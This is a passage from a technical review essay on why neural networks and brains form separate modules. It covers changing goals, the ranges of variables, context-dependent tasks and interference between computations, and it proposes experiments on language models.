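Clune and colleagues obtained modules by penalising networks for their connections. Kashtan and Alon (2005) had already obtained them without this penalty, by repeatedly changing the networks' task. Later studies of fixed tasks found properties of the data that make it easier to keep two functions apart, or possible to do so with fewer resources.

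### Goals that keep changing

Kashtan and Alon evolved networks through random changes and selection, using "modularly varying" goals, which changed over time but always combined the same subgoals. For example, a logic circuit with four inputs might first have to report whether x differs from y *and* z differs from w, and later whether x differs from y *or* z differs from w. Both goals need the same two comparisons, and only the last step is different.

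Under such goals, the networks evolved a module for each subgoal, and after each change of goal they quickly rewired the connections between modules. Under a constant goal, they usually didn't become modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* adds that, under a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that improve its performance and make it less modular.

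Kashtan and Alon suggest that switching goals drives the population towards networks that are only a few steps from a good solution to either goal. This can favour separation, for example in a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a small penalty on large weights.

1. In the first period, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Any weights with a + b = 1 will do, and the cheapest are a = b = 0.5.
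2. In the second period, x₁ is 1, x₂ is −1 and the correct output is still 1. This requires a − b = 1, and the cheapest weights are 0.5 and −0.5.
3. The only weights that are right in both periods are a = 1 and b = 0, which ignore x₂.

A network that faces only the first goal gains nothing by leaving the mixed solution. If the goals keep switching, the network has to change least when it stays close to the separate solution. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) analyses a simple model of such evolution mathematically and suggests why changing goals can make evolution much faster.

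In this example, a network that had to get both cases right at once would end up with the same weights, so the goals may not need to alternate. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* supports this with a model of gene regulation, in which genes switch each other on and off. Modules evolved when a network had to produce new patterns of gene activity while preserving old ones. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, selection for a second pattern raised the average normalised modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46 (standard deviation about 1 for each). The increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

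Other simulations suggest the effect of changing goals depends on details of the model. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target pattern alternated, but modularity didn't increase for any combination of parameters. It also didn't increase when the host-parasite contest that drove the changes depended on only half of the pattern.

Whether modules evolve also depends on the kind of mutation. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* studied goals in which particular groups of inputs affect particular groups of outputs. Modules evolved when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. Multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 leaves the connection weak, whereas adding 0.5 makes it strong. Ordinary training adds corrections to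 the weights, but these aren't random, so neither result applies to it directly.

The evidence from living organisms is disputed. Bacteria from variable environments seemed to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questions the link.

### The cost of mixing two variables

A network can also separate its functions when its goal never changes. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives when this saves energy. In its model, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of some variables plus a constant offset, and it can't be negative. A second set of weights must recover every variable exactly from the neurons. The best network that meets these conditions has the lowest sum of average squared activity and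 a penalty for large weights.

Two variables, s₁ and s₂, can share a neuron or have one each:

mixed: z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b
separate: z′ = w₁s₁ + b′ and z″ = w₂s₂ + b″

Suppose both variables have an average of zero and are uncorrelated. The average of z² is then w₁² times the average of s₁², plus w₂² times the average of s₂², plus b². The two separate neurons together have the same first two terms, plus b′² + b″². Mixing therefore uses less energy when

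b² < b′² + b″²

Each offset must be just large enough to keep its neuron from going negative. With positive weights, b′ must cancel the lowest value of w₁s₁, b″ the lowest value of w₂s₂, and b the lowest value of their sum. If both variables can be at their lowest in the same example, b = b′ + b″. Then b² exceeds b′² + b″² by 2b′b″, which favours separate neurons. If the two are never at their lowest together, b can be smaller, and b² may be less than b′² + b″², which would favour mixing.

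The table gives the energy, meaning the average squared activity, when both weights are 1 and the four listed combinations are equally common.

| Combinations of s₁ and s₂ | Mixed offset | Separate offsets | Mixed energy | Separate energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 |

To recover both variables, the network also needs a neuron for their difference, because one mixed neuron can't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). If both mixed neurons have weights of 0.71 in absolute value, as in the earlier rotated network, the weight penalty is the same as in the separate version. The total energies are again 6 against 4 for the first row and 2 against 3 for the second.

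The variables are uncorrelated in both rows, so correlation doesn't explain the difference. Separation doesn't require statistical independence either. Suppose 96% of the examples come from the second row and 1% are at each of the four corners in the first. The variables are strongly dependent, since s₂ is nearly always 0 when s₁ is 1. But the mixed neuron now needs an offset of 2 to cover the rare case of (−1, −1), so its energy is 5.04, compared with 3.04 for separate neurons. Whether the neurons separate depends on which combinations of extreme values can occur, however rarely.

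### The general condition and its tests

For two variables that may be correlated, the best network keeps them separate if, for every pair of non-zero weights,

m(w)² + 2w₁w₂c > w₁²m₁² + w₂²m₂²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the lowest values of s₁ and s₂, m(w) is the lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, and c is the covariance of the variables. All values are relative to the average, and each variable's sign is chosen so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. With more variables, each one adds a term on the right and each pair adds a covariance term on the left. If even one choice of weights breaks the condition, the best network mixes at least some variables.

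The data don't have to reach the exact corner, where both variables are at their lowest. If the variables are uncorrelated and each has a lowest value of −1, weights of 1 satisfy the condition when the lowest sum in the data is below −1.41, compared with −2 at the corner. The condition also doesn't depend on how strongly the weights are penalised relative to activity.

Dorrell and colleagues generated many datasets and computed the best linear network for each. The condition correctly predicted which networks would have mixed units, but a measure of statistical dependence did not. In one case, removing a single data point changed the best network from one with separate units to one with mixed units.

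They also trained nonlinear networks, which the proof doesn't cover. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). When activity couldn't be negative and both activity and weights were penalised, the hidden neurons encoded either "what" or "where", as long as all combinations were equally common. Without these constraints, the neurons didn't separate the two. Removing combinations at the corners, such as the lowest "what" with the lowest "where", made neurons respond to both. Removing the combinations along the diagonal didn't, even though this changed the data more. Networks trained to reproduce their inputs, including one trained on realistic images, showed the same pattern.

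The same rule explains a result in linear recurrent networks. A network that has to produce two oscillations represents them in mixed units if one frequency is an exact multiple of the other, and in separate units if the ratio of the frequencies is irrational. An oscillation and one at twice its frequency stay in step, so some combinations of high and low values never occur, whereas with an irrational ratio practically every combination eventually does.

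The theory also explains a conflict between two animal experiments. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, encoded only location in one experiment and a mixture of location and reward in the other. In both experiments, rewards were more common in some places, but only the second made certain combinations of location and reward impossible. To simulate this, Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track its own position and its distance and direction from a reward. Its neurons encoded its own position separately from the reward information when some of the training rooms had randomly placed rewards, but mixed them when every room had rewards in fixed places.

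In one of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. To an observer who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of those two. Some neurons that appear to serve several functions may therefore serve a single function that researchers have not measured.

These results concern neurons that each encode one variable, so they don't directly explain how a large part with many functions forms. The theory also assumes more neurons than variables, which excludes the shortage of neurons that makes superposition useful. Because it requires the network to recover every variable exactly, it exaggerates the influence of rare examples. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, very improbable data points no longer affected the best network.

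### Context and the form of the input

In many tasks, the right response to the same object depends on the situation. Suppose a shopper should choose a ripe banana to eat today but an unripe one to eat tomorrow. No weighted sum of ripeness and day can give the right answer in both cases. The scores for "ripe, today" and "unripe, tomorrow" have the same total as those for "unripe, today" and "ripe, tomorrow", because each pair contains every value once. The two right choices therefore can't both score higher than the two wrong ones.

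A hidden layer can solve a task that depends on context, such as today or tomorrow, by using some neurons only for today and others only for tomorrow. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied when networks do so. Their networks had one hidden layer and typically received three variables that mattered for the decision, two that indicated the context and four that were irrelevant. They varied the number of yes-or-no tasks in each context. They also varied the input, from a form in which each variable had its own direction to one in which each direction stood for a particular combination, such as "green and square and today".

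When each variable had its own direction, the hidden layer split into groups of neurons that were active in one context and nearly silent in the other, whether the network was trained on one task or ten. No such groups formed when the inputs were combinations of the variables. In that case, networks trained on only a few tasks had no modular structure, while those trained on more tasks kept the contexts in separate directions of activity but used the same neurons for both.

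Johnston and Fusi explain the effect of the number of tasks by counting the ways to divide the problem. The banana task can also be divided by ripeness, since the answer for ripe bananas depends only on the day. But suppose the network also has to choose large bananas today and small ones tomorrow. Dividing by ripeness doesn't help with the second task, and dividing by size doesn't help with the first, so only a division by day works for both. As the number of tasks grows, a division by context (here, the day) always works, while the alternatives quickly disappear.

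If the inputs are already combinations, a weighted sum can solve the task without dividing the hidden layer into separate units. The hidden layer then takes its structure from the required outputs, which fits the finding in *Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior* that modular outputs lead to modular weights.

Most inputs in the study were between the two extremes, and the outcome depended on which component the network could learn from faster. Johnston and Fusi trained networks on each component alone. The groups of neurons began to disappear at about the point where learning from combinations became faster than learning from single variables. Irrelevant variables slow learning from combinations, so networks given more of them kept their groups over a wider range of inputs.

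Separation had drawbacks as well as benefits. Networks whose inputs had a direction for each variable were faster at learning both new tasks in familiar contexts and new contexts that followed the same rules as an old one. When the new context had unrelated rules, the networks with the most mixed inputs learned faster than the most modular ones, although the pattern across all conditions was less regular.

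How a network learns also affects whether its units are separate or mixed. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022) distinguishes "lazy" learning, where the hidden layer remains a random expansion of the input, from "rich" learning, where hidden neurons come to favour the relevant features. Lazy learning is faster but less robust.

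These findings make it hard to predict whether a language model will form separate units. Its middle layers receive the output of many earlier layers, and that output may already combine many variables. If so, Johnston and Fusi's results suggest that context alone would produce separate directions more readily than separate groups of neurons.

### Does separation protect computations from each other?

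Han and colleagues propose that language models keep different kinds of reasoning apart to avoid interference. They look for the cause in the prediction task itself, since predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, for example, can require grammar, logic, physics and a guess about someone's motives. They also consider energy, because neural activity accounts for roughly 20% of the human body's energy use and a brain saves energy if only a few neurons are active at once, but a language model's training objective doesn't penalise active neurons.

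They describe two kinds of interference. The first occurs while the model processes text, when the codes for computations running at the same time can interfere with each other. The second occurs during learning, when a change that improves one ability can damage another that uses the same weights.

The second kind is easy to calculate for a neuron's outgoing weights. Suppose the output is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activities of two neurons. Training on one example changes each weight in proportion to that neuron's activity. For another example, with activities g₁ and g₂, the output therefore changes in proportion to

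h₁g₁ + h₂g₂

If two neurons have activities (1, 0) in the first example and (0, 1) in the second, the products of each neuron's two activities sum to zero, and learning the first example doesn't affect the second. The sum is also zero for (1, 1) and (1, −1), although both examples use both neurons. Orthogonal activity patterns are therefore enough to prevent this interference, even when they share neurons. If activity can't be negative, however, the sum is zero only when no neuron is active in both examples, so orthogonal patterns must use different neurons. This agrees with the finding by Driscoll and colleagues that clusters of neurons carry the motifs in networks with positive activities.

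In the models that Han and colleagues studied, feed-forward neurons can take negative values. Interference therefore explains why these models might separate their computations, but something else must explain why the separation is visible in individual neurons. One candidate is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, though Dorrell and colleagues needed a penalty on activity as well.

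If computations separate because they collide during processing, those that often run together should be the most separate, and those that never run together could share neurons. The language results fit this prediction, because a model needs grammar whenever it reasons about a text, and language neurons overlap least with those of the other domains. But most of the language tasks test a choice between word forms, which could explain the low overlap more simply. In Johnston and Fusi's networks, the two contexts never occurred together but still had separate neurons, so separation does not require collisions during processing.

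If interference during learning causes separation, then separation should be greatest where improving one ability would damage another, and tasks with compatible solutions should share units. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, 20 recurrent networks learned five kinds of choice together. Four kinds used largely the same directions of activity. The fifth, in which the options appeared one after another, used nearly separate directions because it required memory. This fits the prediction, but a task that needs a different computation might use different directions even if sharing did no harm.

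Learning tasks one after another should make interference worse and increase separation. Wu and colleagues found more modular wiring after such training, which fits this prediction. Wang's group found shared neurons, but this is only weak evidence against it, because protecting the old weights may have made separate neurons unnecessary.

Han and colleagues didn't train any models, so they couldn't vary the amount of interference. Their comparisons of prompts make it unlikely that differences in wording explain the whole division, but they don't show that interference explains the rest.

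Training several copies of a model on artificial text could distinguish between these explanations. The text would contain two kinds of problem, such as keeping track of quantities and keeping track of who knows what. Both kinds would use the same names, sentence patterns and possible answers. Each copy would see the same number of problems of each kind, but their arrangement would differ between copies. The table shows whether each explanation predicts separate or shared neurons.

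| Training text | Collisions during processing | Interference in learning | Differences in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two computations, same wording, both needed in each passage | separate | separate | shared |
| Two computations, same wording, one needed in each passage | shared | separate | shared |
| One computation, two vocabularies in different passages | shared | shared | separate |

The prediction for learning assumes that the two computations conflict. Researchers could check this by measuring how much a training step on one kind of problem raises the error on the other. They would also have to compare copies that perform equally well and ablate the neurons, since two sets of neurons can differ without either being necessary.

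A further test would force some copies of the network to use the same neurons for both computations. If sharing neurons hurts because the computations interfere when they run together, these copies should do worse mainly on passages that need both at once. If it hurts because it makes learning harder, they should learn more slowly or forget one skill while training on the other, even when each passage needs only one.
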